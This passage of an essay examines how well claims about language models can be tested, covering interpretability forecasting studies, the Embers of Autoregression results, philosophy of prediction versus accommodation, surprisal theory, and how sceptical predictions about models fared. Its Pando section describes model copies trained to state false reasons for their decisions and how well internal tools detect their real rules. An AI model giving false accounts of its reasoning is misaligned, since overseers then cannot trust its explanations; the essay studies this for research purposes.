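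A sign that isn't a cause can stop working without warning. The forecasts from special heads depend on a correlation across similarly trained networks, and their score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the settings were new. Huang and colleagues found that causal features gave the most reliable forecasts, but they studied new questions to one model, not new models, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A cause seems to be the safer guide to how one model will handle a new kind of input, while a correlation can be good enough for sorting many similar models.

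Causal tests can also mislead when researchers run them only on familiar inputs. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings often changed a great deal. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. The networks may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who removes a part, sees no change on ordinary inputs and concludes that the part is irrelevant could be badly wrong about unusual inputs. Causal explanations should therefore be tested with interventions on the kinds of input they are supposed to cover.

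Attention patterns were clearly predictive in these small networks, though finding out what they predicted required a population of similar networks. The results also count against one of the ratings by Lee and colleagues, who judge that attention patterns are not predictive.

### How much does looking inside add?

Users can sometimes learn what rule a model follows by asking it. In those cases, a tool that recovers the rule from activations adds nothing, and an experiment that ignores this possibility will give the tool undeserved credit. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a test to separate what such a tool reveals from what asking reveals. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a copy might receive ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it by a rule that used only one to four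 of them. They also trained a third of the copies to state their real reasons and a third to state false ones. The rest received no training in giving reasons.

The forecaster was itself a language model. GPT-5.1 saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one extra tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to the copy's other 90 inputs. The table gives the percentage of decisions that the forecasts got right:

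| What the forecaster had besides ten decisions | No training in giving reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how much a decision would change if the numbers representing one of the facts changed slightly, and relevance patching estimates each fact's contribution in a related way. These were the only internal methods that reliably helped, adding three to six points. Asking a copy for its reasons worked better than any tool when those reasons were true, but slightly worse than looking at the ten decisions alone when they were false.

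Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that used no activations and no language model. It searched for simple decision rules that fitted the ten examples and combined their predictions by vote. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three conditions, and was almost level with relevance patching on copies that gave false reasons. The program had an unfair advantage because it assumed the right general form of rule, but it shows how strong a forecast based only on behaviour can be when that form is known.

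They also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

The gain is the difference between the best possible forecasts with and without the tool. *I* is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's next answer, beyond what the forecaster already knows from the input, the past decisions and the stated reasons. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If *I* is 0.02, the tool can improve accuracy by at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the stated reasons already determine the answer, *I* is zero and no tool can improve the best forecast.

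Most of the tools failed because they detected the wrong thing, which for many was mostly the model's reading of the question. The model has to represent a car's colour to read the question, whether or not colour affects its decision. In the car scenario, whether a fact was part of the rule explained about 55% of the variation in relevance patching's scores. It explained only 2% for the logit lens, a method that translates each layer's activations directly into words, while which fact it was explained 47%.

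Even relevance patching did poorly on complicated rules. With a rule based on four facts, it raised accuracy only from 57% to 61%, not far above guessing. It was much better at identifying which facts mattered than at finding the exact thresholds, such as how much horsepower was enough. Zhong and colleagues also gave an AI research agent about 25 hours to find a better method, but the 78 variants it tried gained only one or two points. These copies were small and their rules artificial, so other tools might do better on natural behaviour. But natural behaviour is also more complicated, and there is usually no known answer to check the results against.

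### Forecasting errors from the training task

A forecaster can also start from what a model's developers trained it to do. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text would do better when the task, the answer or the input was a likely piece of text, even on problems where likelihood should be irrelevant. They tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks. This approach differs from the redescription fallacy because they used the training task to generate hypotheses, and did not conclude that predicting text is all a model does.

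Shift ciphers are the clearest example. To decode one, you move every letter back by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, and a shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13. But a shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common on the internet, because people use it to hide jokes and spoilers. GPT-4 decoded one sentence correctly with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

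| What McCoy and colleagues varied | Task | GPT-4 on the likelier version | GPT-4 on the less likely version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating into a common or a rare form of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| The answer | Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The answer | Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding a sentence in a shift cipher | 21% | 11% |

The predictions came before the tests, specified where GPT-4 would do well and badly, and didn't require examining the model's internals. They therefore meet most of the standard that mechanisms are supposed to meet. They are also easy to make, since anyone can estimate how common a phrase is. But they concern averages, so they don't specify which low-probability sentences GPT-4 would get right, or whether it went wrong while shifting the letters or only at the end, when a more familiar sentence replaced the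 right one. A description of the mechanism could provide both details, even where the simpler predictions succeed.

Later models are a harder test because developers now train them to reason as well as to predict text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, one of the earliest of these models, did substantially better than earlier models on many of the tasks but still showed the same pattern of doing better when probabilities were high. This supports the theory, though less strongly than the original results, because the theory could have survived either outcome. Training on text might explain why the pattern remained, but if it had disappeared, training for reasoning might have explained that too.

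The GPT-4 figures are out of date, and leading models of 2026 are very unlikely to have its trouble with multiplying by 7/5. A model that can write and run a short program can also decode any shift cipher exactly, although that success would belong to the model and its tool together. Probability may still matter in these models. The theory predicts a gap between likely and unlikely cases, which accuracy can't reveal if a model gets everything right. A tester could look for the gap in a 2026 model by using tasks hard enough to produce some errors, or by comparing how much reasoning the model needs for likely and unlikely answers. The tester should decide beforehand how small a gap would count against the theory, because otherwise any perfect score could be dismissed on the grounds that the task was too easy.

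### From small networks to frontier models

The best-controlled studies use models far smaller than the leading ones. The bracket networks have 53,000 to 153,000 weights, and the networks that form English questions have about 19 million. The hidden-rule experiments used a model with about 2 billion weights, and counterfactual simulation mainly used one with 8 billion. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial product, but it is no longer among the strongest models, and the forecast about it concerns one narrow skill.

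Li and colleagues' method would be hard to apply to frontier models for reasons besides their size. It took hundreds of networks to learn which attention patterns went with which rule, and training 270 frontier models for comparison is impractical. They also expect single attention heads to matter less in larger models. And because they wrote the training data themselves, they could define exactly which inputs were familiar and which were not. A company might avoid training many models by comparing many skills within one, checking whether some internal pattern on familiar inputs predicts which skills will still work on unfamiliar ones.

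A mechanism that is almost always right on a single step may still not tell us whether a long answer will be right. The line-breaking mechanism determines a single token, but a model that reasons before answering may take thousands of steps. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of being right, and one mistake spoils the answer, the whole answer will be right only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Models can also check their work and correct mistakes, which makes the true figure higher but harder to predict, because researchers then have to understand the checking as well.

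A realistic test on a frontier model would therefore start with a short task that is easy to score, such as arithmetic or laying out a table. Researchers with access to the weights would use the model's mechanism to forecast its errors on an unfamiliar kind of input. A rival team, or another language model, would forecast them from the model's past answers and how common each task is in ordinary text. Both sides should record their forecasts before anyone runs the test, because a large model has so many heads and features that a researcher who has already seen the failures can almost always find some internal pattern that correlates with them.

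## Why does a theory lose credit when it is adjusted after each result?

An explanation devised after a test can still be true, so it isn't obvious why it should earn less credit than a forecast. Philosophers have argued about this since at least the 1840s. They distinguish accommodation, which is fitting a theory to a known result, from novel prediction, which is deriving a result that nobody used to build the theory.

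### Adjustments that nobody can test

Karl Popper is probably the most famous defender of prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Popper distrusted Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis because their supporters could explain anything that happened. Einstein's theory of relativity impressed him because it could easily have turned out wrong.

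Popper called a hypothesis ad hoc if someone introduces it to deal with one difficulty and nobody can test it in any other way. Suppose someone claims that a chatbot understands tenancy agreements, but the chatbot gives the wrong answer about who pays for a broken window. If the person replies that the chatbot was having an off day, and the wrong answer is the only sign of that, the reply is ad hoc. It saves the claim from a failed prediction but yields no new prediction that anyone can test. If the person instead blames the length of the contract, anyone can test that explanation by shortening the contract and asking again.

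Popper's better objection to ad hoc changes was that scientists should look for theories that rule out more, and an ad hoc change leaves a theory ruling out no more than before. He also objected that explaining a wrong answer by an off day is circular when the wrong answer is the only evidence of the off day. This is a poor argument, because an explanation can be supported by the thing it explains without being circular. For example, footprints in snow are evidence that someone walked past, and someone's walking past explains the footprints.

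A change made to rescue a theory can still be a good one. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, to reconcile existing physics with a result that seemed to contradict it. Critics could reasonably have called this ad hoc at the time, but other physicists detected the particle in 1956.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where it should be and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, after searching for less than an hour, within one degree of the predicted place. A random guess along the planets' path around the sky would come that close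 about once in 180 tries (2 degrees out of 360).

Mercury's orbit also didn't fit Newton's theory. Its nearest point to the Sun was shifting by 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicted, or about a hundredth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun. An amateur astronomer reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier announced a new planet, Vulcan. He published dates on which it would cross the Sun again. When it didn't appear, he changed its orbit to fit other reported sightings and published more dates. Astronomers were still looking for Vulcan during eclipses in 1908. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for the whole 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

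Le Verrier adjusted the theory in the same way for Uranus and Mercury, so adjustment can't be the fault in itself. His first proposal about Mercury was as reasonable as the one about Uranus, because astronomers could tell from it what to look for and where. Each revised orbit came with new dates to check, so even these revisions weren't ad hoc in Popper's sense. They were ad hoc in a weaker sense that the philosopher Elie Zahar later described, in which a change yields new predictions but none of them has come true.

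Le Verrier's success with Neptune didn't show that all his assumptions were right. He placed the planet much too far from the Sun, and got its direction right partly because that error had little effect on the direction over the years he was analyzing.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Imre Lakatos thought Popper's account of refutation was too simple. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he argued that scientists work on research programmes, each with a "hard core" of claims that they refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they change when something goes wrong. In Newton's programme, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, and the belt included the assumed number of planets.

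Logic permits this. Newton's laws alone don't specify what anyone will see in the sky. They do so only with assumptions about where the planets are and how heavy they are, so a failed prediction has this form:

if (hard core and belt), then O
not O
therefore not (hard core and belt)

Something in the brackets is false, but the failure doesn't show which part.

Lakatos therefore judged a programme by what its changes lead to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if people change the theory only to fit facts they already know. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which had predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society.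 When neither happened, Marxists devised explanations for both failures.

Lakatos also wanted people to be patient with young programmes. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun implies a small yearly shift in the positions of nearby stars. Astronomers looked for this shift but didn't detect it until 1838, nearly three hundred years after he proposed the theory, because their instruments weren't good enough. It would have been a mistake to drop the theory at the first failure.

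Lakatos's standard is hard to apply during a dispute because he set no deadline for a programme to start making good predictions. He also said it was not dishonest to stick with a degenerating programme, as long as everyone can see its record. His standard is better for comparing the records of two programmes than for deciding when to abandon one.

### What an adjustment costs

A short calculation shows why a flexible theory gains less credit from the same result. Suppose a test has ten possible results. A firm theory gives result 7 a probability of 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 among the remaining nine. A flexible theory has ten versions, each of which predicts a different result with certainty. Nothing in the theory favours any version, so it gives every result a probability of 0.1. Someone who considers the two theories equally probable then runs the test and gets result 7.

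| Theory | Probability before the test | Probability it gave to result 7 | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm theory | 50% | 0.9 | 90% |
| Flexible theory, version 7 | 5% | 1 | 10% |
| Flexible theory, the other nine versions | 45% | 0 | 0% |

The result favours the firm theory by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine to one. A supporter of the flexible theory may now adopt version 7, which fits the result even better than the firm theory does. But version 7 had only a tenth of the flexible theory's probability to begin with, so the odds are still nine to one. The result doubled version 7's probability while reducing that of the flexible theory as a whole from 50% to 10%.

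Whoever proposed the firm theory took a risk to get this advantage. A result of 3 would have had a probability of only about 0.011 under the firm theory, and the odds would have been nine to one in favour of the flexible theory.

A theory doesn't lose much credit from a single adjustment. If the supporter now keeps to version 7, and it gives the next result a probability of 1 where the firm theory gives 0.9, the odds against it fall slightly, from 9 to 8.1. The theory loses far more credit if the supporter goes back to all ten versions before every test and chooses again afterwards. After three tests like the first one, the odds against it would be 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to one.

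The calculation doesn't prove that flexible theories are false. Someone who had good reason to think the flexible theory 99 times as probable as the firm one would still think it 11 times as probable after the first test. The calculation also assumes that each theory gives definite probabilities. Many claims about machines don't, so nobody can calculate how much a result supports or weakens them.

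### Fitting the noise

Accommodation carries another risk when measurements contain random error. A theory with enough adjustable parts can match the errors along with the real pattern, and will then predict new data badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

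They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie sees everything before she builds hers. If other people can examine both theories, they can check for overfitting directly. One way to do this is a score that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version) − k

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parts. Suppose a straight line, which has two, gives some data a log probability of −30, and a wavy curve with ten gives them −25. Subtracting *k* gives scores of −32 for the line and −35 for the curve, so the line should predict new data better even though it fits the old data worse. Once people have these scores, it doesn't matter whether a theory predicted the data or was fitted to them afterward. But if they can't see how the theories were built, Penny's successful predictions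 are evidence that she didn't overfit. Annie's good fit isn't evidence of that, because overfitting would also produce a good fit.

Nobody knows how to count the adjustable parts of claims like "it understands" or "it only matches patterns". People who make them are therefore usually in Annie's position, and a record of successful predictions matters more for them than for someone fitting a curve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply a similar idea to explanations of neural networks. They prefer explanations that are "hard to vary", meaning that any small change either makes the explanation fit the data worse or adds more complexity than the improved fit justifies.

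### Does it matter when someone found the result?

There is a respectable case against giving prediction any special credit, since a theory either implies a result or doesn't, whenever the experiment is done. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions are good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar", and the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Keynes thought predictions seem special because people who propose a theory before they have the data usually have some other reason to believe it.

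The case of Mercury supports Mill and Keynes. Astronomers had known about the 43 arcseconds for more than fifty years when Einstein explained them, yet they are still strong evidence for general relativity. The nine-to-one calculation also supports Mill and Keynes, because it depends only on how probable each theory made the result before anyone chose a version to fit it, regardless of when the result was discovered.

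The philosopher Patrick Maher tried to show that advance prediction matters with a story about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, writes them down and guesses that the next will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would trust the second person's last guess more, because the chance of getting 99 tosses right by luck is about 1 in 10³⁰, so that person probably has a reliable method. But Marc Lange pointed out that the difference nearly disappears if the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, because both people then have an obvious pattern to extend. On Lange's account, the credit depends on whether the parts of the hypothesis belong together, and advance prediction is only a sign that they do.

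John Worrall holds that how a result supports a theory depends on whether the theorist needed it to build the theory. Physicists can shine sodium light through two slits and calculate the light's wavelength from the pattern of light and dark bands. The bands then support a wave theory with that wavelength, but only for someone who already has reason to accept that light is a wave. They can't provide that reason, because the physicists used them to set a wavelength that the theory had left open. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern for a single slit, that result supports the wave theory itself. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first, and argues that Maher's account is a less well-formulated version of his own.

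Deborah Mayo asks instead whether the test would probably have exposed the claim if it had been false. A teacher who calculates that a class's average exam mark is 61 builds that claim entirely from the marks, yet the marks support it as strongly as anything could, because a wrong average would not have matched them. By contrast, one study compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. Someone who checks 100 unrelated pairs at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five "significant" correlations by chance. Picking out those five afterwards does not test them, since the search would have turned up something even if no real connections existed.

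Worrall's and Mayo's standards mostly agree in practice, and both seem better than checking whether the prediction came before the result. Worrall's is easier to apply to a theory with clearly adjustable parts. Mayo's also excludes predictions so safe that they would have come true even if the theory were false, which checking dates would miss.

Predictions can even be worse than accommodations in one respect. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that people are less likely to have manipulated data that a theorist accommodated than data the theorist predicted. Similarly, an AI company that predicts its next model will pass a certain test could train the model for that test, so an outsider should keep the questions secret.

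### When revision is legitimate

A revision is acceptable if it has consequences beyond the failure that prompted it and its supporters then let someone test them. It is also acceptable if separate evidence supports it. During the solar eclipse of 1919, British astronomers measured how far the Sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arcseconds. Two sets of photographs supported this prediction. A third did not, but the astronomers discarded it because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends this decision against the suspicion that they were explaining away a bad result, because they had evidence of the damage besides the unwelcome measurement. The philosopher Robert Hudson has argued that this evidence was weaker than her defense suggests.

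People can also legitimately revise what a word requires. *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay on how people judge AI, describes a student who had close friends online and had never thought much about what made them friends. Thinking about AI companions made the student notice an assumption behind these friendships, that friends would meet if one travelled near the other. The student hadn't invented this requirement to exclude machines, because a human friend who came to town without getting in touch would already have caused hurt. The same check applies when someone raises the standard for "understanding" after a machine meets the old one. The new requirement may have been part of the concept all along if people already apply it to each other, but it probably wasn't if it appears only when a machine is about to pass.

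*Summits and Goalposts* also says critics should give a positive account of what is missing and a new way to measure it. This is fair, and it applies equally to people who excuse a model's failure. Anyone who narrows a claim should say so. Evidence that a model understands short contracts with no unusual clauses doesn't restore the broader claim that it understands contracts.

### A theory that fits every reader

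A recent dispute in language science shows how a respectable theory can become too flexible without anyone intending it. Psychologists want to know why some words take longer to read than others. Surprisal theory says that a word is harder to process the less a reader expects it. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, given the words before it:

difficulty = a × surprisal + b

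Here *a* is a positive constant and *b* is a baseline that can vary with the preceding words. The probabilities come from a language model and stand in for the reader's expectations.

Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that this says nothing until someone specifies which language model to use. For almost any pattern of difficulty, there is a language model that makes the theory come out true. The recipe is to give each possible next word a probability proportional to e^(−difficulty). Suppose that only three words can follow "She fed the", and that ordinary readers find "cat" easy and "piano" hard. Now imagine strange readers who have the opposite reaction:

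| Next word | Ordinary readers: difficulty | Probability that fits | Surprisal | Strange readers: difficulty | Probability that fits | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| horse | 2 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| piano | 3 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

In every row, difficulty equals surprisal plus 0.59, so the theory fits both groups perfectly. It can't be wrong about either, because someone can always choose the probabilities to match.

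Cotterell compares this to Newton's second law, F = ma. If "force" means whatever makes the equation true, no experiment can refute the law. The law can be tested only when physicists specify the forces separately, for example by saying that a spring pulls in proportion to how far it has been stretched.

For about twenty years, researchers mostly did specify the language model separately, though they rarely said why. They assumed that readers' expectations match the statistics of written text, so they used models trained to predict text. This assumption made surprisal theory testable because it implied a risky prediction, that models which predict text better should also predict reading times better. At first they did. But Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that the improvement stops at a certain model size and then reverses, and later studies found the same with other models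 and texts.

Researchers have since shown that the theory is easy to repair. Ordinary language models underestimate how much people slow down at sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell", where readers have to go back and work out that "raced" means "that was raced". In 2026 Ryo Yoshida and colleagues trained models further on people's reading times for such sentences, and the models then predicted roughly the right amount of slowing. Cotterell thinks work of this kind resembles the search for Vulcan more than the search for Neptune. Le Verrier's later changes to Vulcan's orbit are a closer parallel, since his original proposal was a reasonable guess. Yoshida and colleagues note that being able to build such models may make the theory unfalsifiable in practice.

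The word "tautological" is somewhat too strong for the theory as psychologists use it. Cotterell's recipe relies on a baseline that can change freely with every context, and Cotterell accepts that the proof would have a gap without this freedom. The theory also implies that one language model should fit all readers, which researchers could test. The retrained models still failed to reproduce some effects of limited memory, so fitting them to one kind of sentence didn't make them fit everything. A retrained model could gain new credit if it predicted reading times for a different kind of sentence without further adjustment.

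Cotterell's remedy is to derive the language model from facts about readers other than their reading times. Michael Hahn and colleagues did part of this in 2022. They assumed that readers forget some earlier words and keep the ones that best help them predict what comes next. Three experiments confirmed their model's detailed predictions about sentences with one clause inside another. Their account of memory didn't come from reading times, but the underlying probabilities still came from GPT-2, which wasn't chosen for its resemblance to a reader.

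### What each side would have to fix

The claim that a system "only matches patterns" has the same weakness as surprisal theory without a fixed language model, because any set of answers matches some pattern. The claim that the system "understands" is just as flexible if its supporters can blame any failure on how someone asked the question.

Suppose two people disagree about whether a certain model understands how a tenancy agreement divides the cost of repairs. They could write an agreement with an invented rule, under which the tenant pays for anything that breaks on an odd-numbered date and the landlord pays for everything else. They then write 100 questions to which this rule and ordinary practice give opposite answers. Before the test, the person who thinks the model understands has to fix:

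- which model it is, and whether it may use tools or write out its reasoning;
- which sense of "understands" is at issue, such as being able to work out what follows from an unfamiliar rule;
- which excuses would be acceptable, and how to check them (for instance, by asking the model separately whether a date is odd);
- which scores would count against the claim.

The person who thinks the model only matches patterns has to specify the same model and conditions in advance, and also which patterns they think it matches. "It repeats what tenancy agreements usually say" is a definite claim, which implies that the model will mostly give the ordinary answer. "It matches the pattern of applying whatever rule it has been given" is compatible with a perfect score, and is hard to distinguish from understanding the rule in the sense they agreed on.

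They can then put numbers on their forecasts. These are invented, but they show how the bet would work:

| Questions right out of 100 | Probability if it understands | Probability if it repeats ordinary practice | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 or more | 0.80 | 0.10 | Understanding, 8 to 1 |
| 51 to 84 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Repetition, 4 to 3 |
| 50 or fewer | 0.05 | 0.70 | Repetition, 14 to 1 |

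A score of 60 would hardly change either person's view, so they would need a better test. If the score is 40, the person who lost may still suggest that the arbitrary rule confused the model, and may be right. But that is a new claim, which needs its own test with a more natural rule. Until it passes one, the fourteen-to-one ratio still stands.

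## How have theories about the limits of language models fared?

Well before ChatGPT, people published claims about what language models cannot do, and some were definite enough to turn out wrong. Few of them specified their predictions as fully in advance as a proper bet would require. But several named a task, explained why models would fail at it and put a date on both, so anyone can check what happened and how they changed the explanation afterwards.

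### Three plus five

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so in their view no amount of it is enough. They illustrated this with an imaginary octopus that learns English by listening in on a telegraph cable, and also tried some prompts on GPT-2, a 2019 model.

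In one prompt, a person with only some sticks was running from a bear and asked what to do. GPT-2 suggested punching the bear and running to the store, or placing the sticks over one's head. Another prompt was "Three plus five equals". In five attempts to complete it, GPT-2 answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. Bender and Koller wrote that this problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

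The claim about any pure language model was a risky prediction, and it was wrong. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented theirs at a conference. Given a few worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. OpenAI had trained that version only to predict text, so it was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition.

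A defender could answer that text containing sums is not pure form. Bender and Koller had accepted a similar point about computer code on the web, which includes tests that pair a program's inputs with its outputs. They wrote that a learner could get some meaning from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. But nobody equipped GPT-3 to recognise sums. Almost any large collection of text also contains sums, so a claim restricted to text without them would not apply to any model that people use.

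*To Dissect an Octopus* offers another defence, that the scenarios were meant as illustrations, not diagnostic tests. If so, neither GPT-2's wrong answers nor GPT-3's right ones are evidence for or against the argument.

Bender and Koller named one result that would seem to contradict their theory. Some programs learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on translated examples, meaning might seem to be learnable from form. But they added that one could instead conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, so they could have kept their theory even if the programs had succeeded. Current chatbots translate well, but their training text includes many documents along with their translations, so this isn't the result that Bender and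 Koller described.

The argument also covers fewer systems than people often assume. Bender and Koller said that it doesn't apply to models trained on tasks that supply more than form, and developers now train chatbots on people's ratings, problems with checkable answers, and pictures. *Polly Wants a Better Argument* objects that critics still use the argument to dismiss such models. The objection is fair, but because the argument doesn't cover these models, their successes can't refute it either.

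### Broken prompts

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. One, for example, asked for the total number of trophies when someone puts two on a table and then adds another, and GPT-2 answered five. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had been a fair trial of the idea that a machine can learn to think from data alone, and that the idea had failed. That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. It wrote "You are now dead" to continue a story in which a thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it.

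Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander gave the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022) reports that it passed between five and seven of the nine prompts GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks the answers, and scored four and a half out of six on those the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published ones. He argued that these failures couldn't be evidence of a missing ingredient if a larger model of the same kind stopped making them, though he didn't claim that Marcus was wrong about intelligence.

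Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that what matters is whether the same kinds of failure recur, not whether a model now passes particular prompts. He also relayed Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only the prompts that had failed, and so couldn't have noticed any answers that had got worse.

Davis's objection is strong, because a model can appear to improve when it is retested only on the questions it missed. If a model has a one in two chance of getting any question right, it will miss about 50 out of 100, and when asked those 50 again it will get about 25 right even though it hasn't changed. When Davis compared the two versions of GPT-3 on the full set of questions, he found a more modest improvement and some backsliding. Marcus still agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2.

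But Marcus's reply also made his theory harder to test. He asked whether anyone would seriously claim that a model had "solved" physical or social reasoning, and a single mistake is enough to show that it hasn't, though people make mistakes too. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures within a day if OpenAI gave them full access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many, so the bet couldn't have tested one theory against the other. They could instead have bet on how many of 100 new questions, written by someone else, GPT-4 would get wrong compared with a group of adults.

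Marcus's underlying claim was that these systems lack models of the world. Later research suggests that this is true of only some networks. The Othello model keeps a usable record of the board, but the network trained on Manhattan taxi routes produced roads that do not exist.

Alexander made a bet with a reader called Vitor, who thought that image generators failed at complicated scenes because they had no model of the world. They agreed on the prompts, the number of attempts and a deadline of June 2025. After three months, Alexander announced that he had won, but he withdrew the announcement when readers pointed out that the pictures didn't meet the terms. He announced it again in July 2025, after ChatGPT's new image generator had met them. Because the terms were written down, Alexander couldn't count a near miss as a win, and Vitor's prediction was specific enough to be proved wrong.

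### Seven claims in one phrase

In 2021 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together sequences of words according to probabilities and without reference to meaning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, separates seven claims that people have since made with this phrase. Here they are with the post's verdicts, and with the kind of evidence that would count against each:

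| Version | What it claims about a model | What would count against it | The post's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | It only follows statistics about which tokens come after which | Internal states that represent something else | Dead |
| Optimisation artifact | Its skill is a surface pattern that breaks on unfamiliar inputs | Success on inputs that differ systematically from the training text | Ill or dead |
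| Unreasoning | Its internal process is the wrong kind to count as reasoning | Finding the required process inside it | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | It can't revise its beliefs | Evidence changing its later answers | Dead |
| Teleological | It has no goals of its own | Pursuit of one aim through changing circumstances | Ill |
| Social | It can't answer for what it says | A change in how society treats it | Caged and unkillable |
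| Spiritual | It lacks a soul, consciousness or some other non-computational ingredient | No behaviour could | Unkillable |

Suppose a critic says that a chatbot only stitches phrases together. Someone then shows that it can apply an invented rule about repairs to 100 new cases, and the critic replies that a chatbot can't take responsibility for its advice. That may be true, and it matters to a tenant who gets bad advice, but it is a different claim that the test didn't address. If the critic doesn't mention the change, the original theory seems to have survived. The post doesn't accuse critics of doing this deliberately. Different critics can also hold different versions of the theory, which makes them look inconsistent as a group even if each is consistent.

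Some of the verdicts are too quick. In a mathematical sense, the Markovian version is true of any model with fixed weights and a limited context, because the model's next-token probabilities depend only on the tokens in that context. But the model does not read these probabilities from a table of counts, since most long passages have never occurred before and have no counts. Claims that a model uses the wrong internal process can also remain testable once it behaves well, although the post suggests they may become impossible to refute. For example, researchers can swap activations between runs to test the claim that reasoning requires variables that can hold any value.

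A commenter on the post adds a claim that it left out, that models can't connect words with things in the world. The commenter also says that "Only members of a shared social world can understand language" might be either a prediction that models will fail at certain tasks or a rule for using the word "understand", whatever models can do. The commenter has the impression that sceptics have moved from predictions towards rules as models have improved.

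Bender's recent statements partly fit that impression. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender repeated that language models receive only form and that a learner given only form learns only patterns in it. The argument has not changed since 2020, but Bender no longer pairs it with a task that models are supposed to fail. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, write that these systems don't make "mistakes" or answer questions. If that is right, a model's sums, including the ones GPT-2 got wrong, are not evidence for or against understanding.

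Another reason Bender and Inie give is that describing these systems in human terms hides their limitations. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same chatbot, describing it to one group as an assistant and to the other as a text generator, and counting how many wrong answers each group notices.

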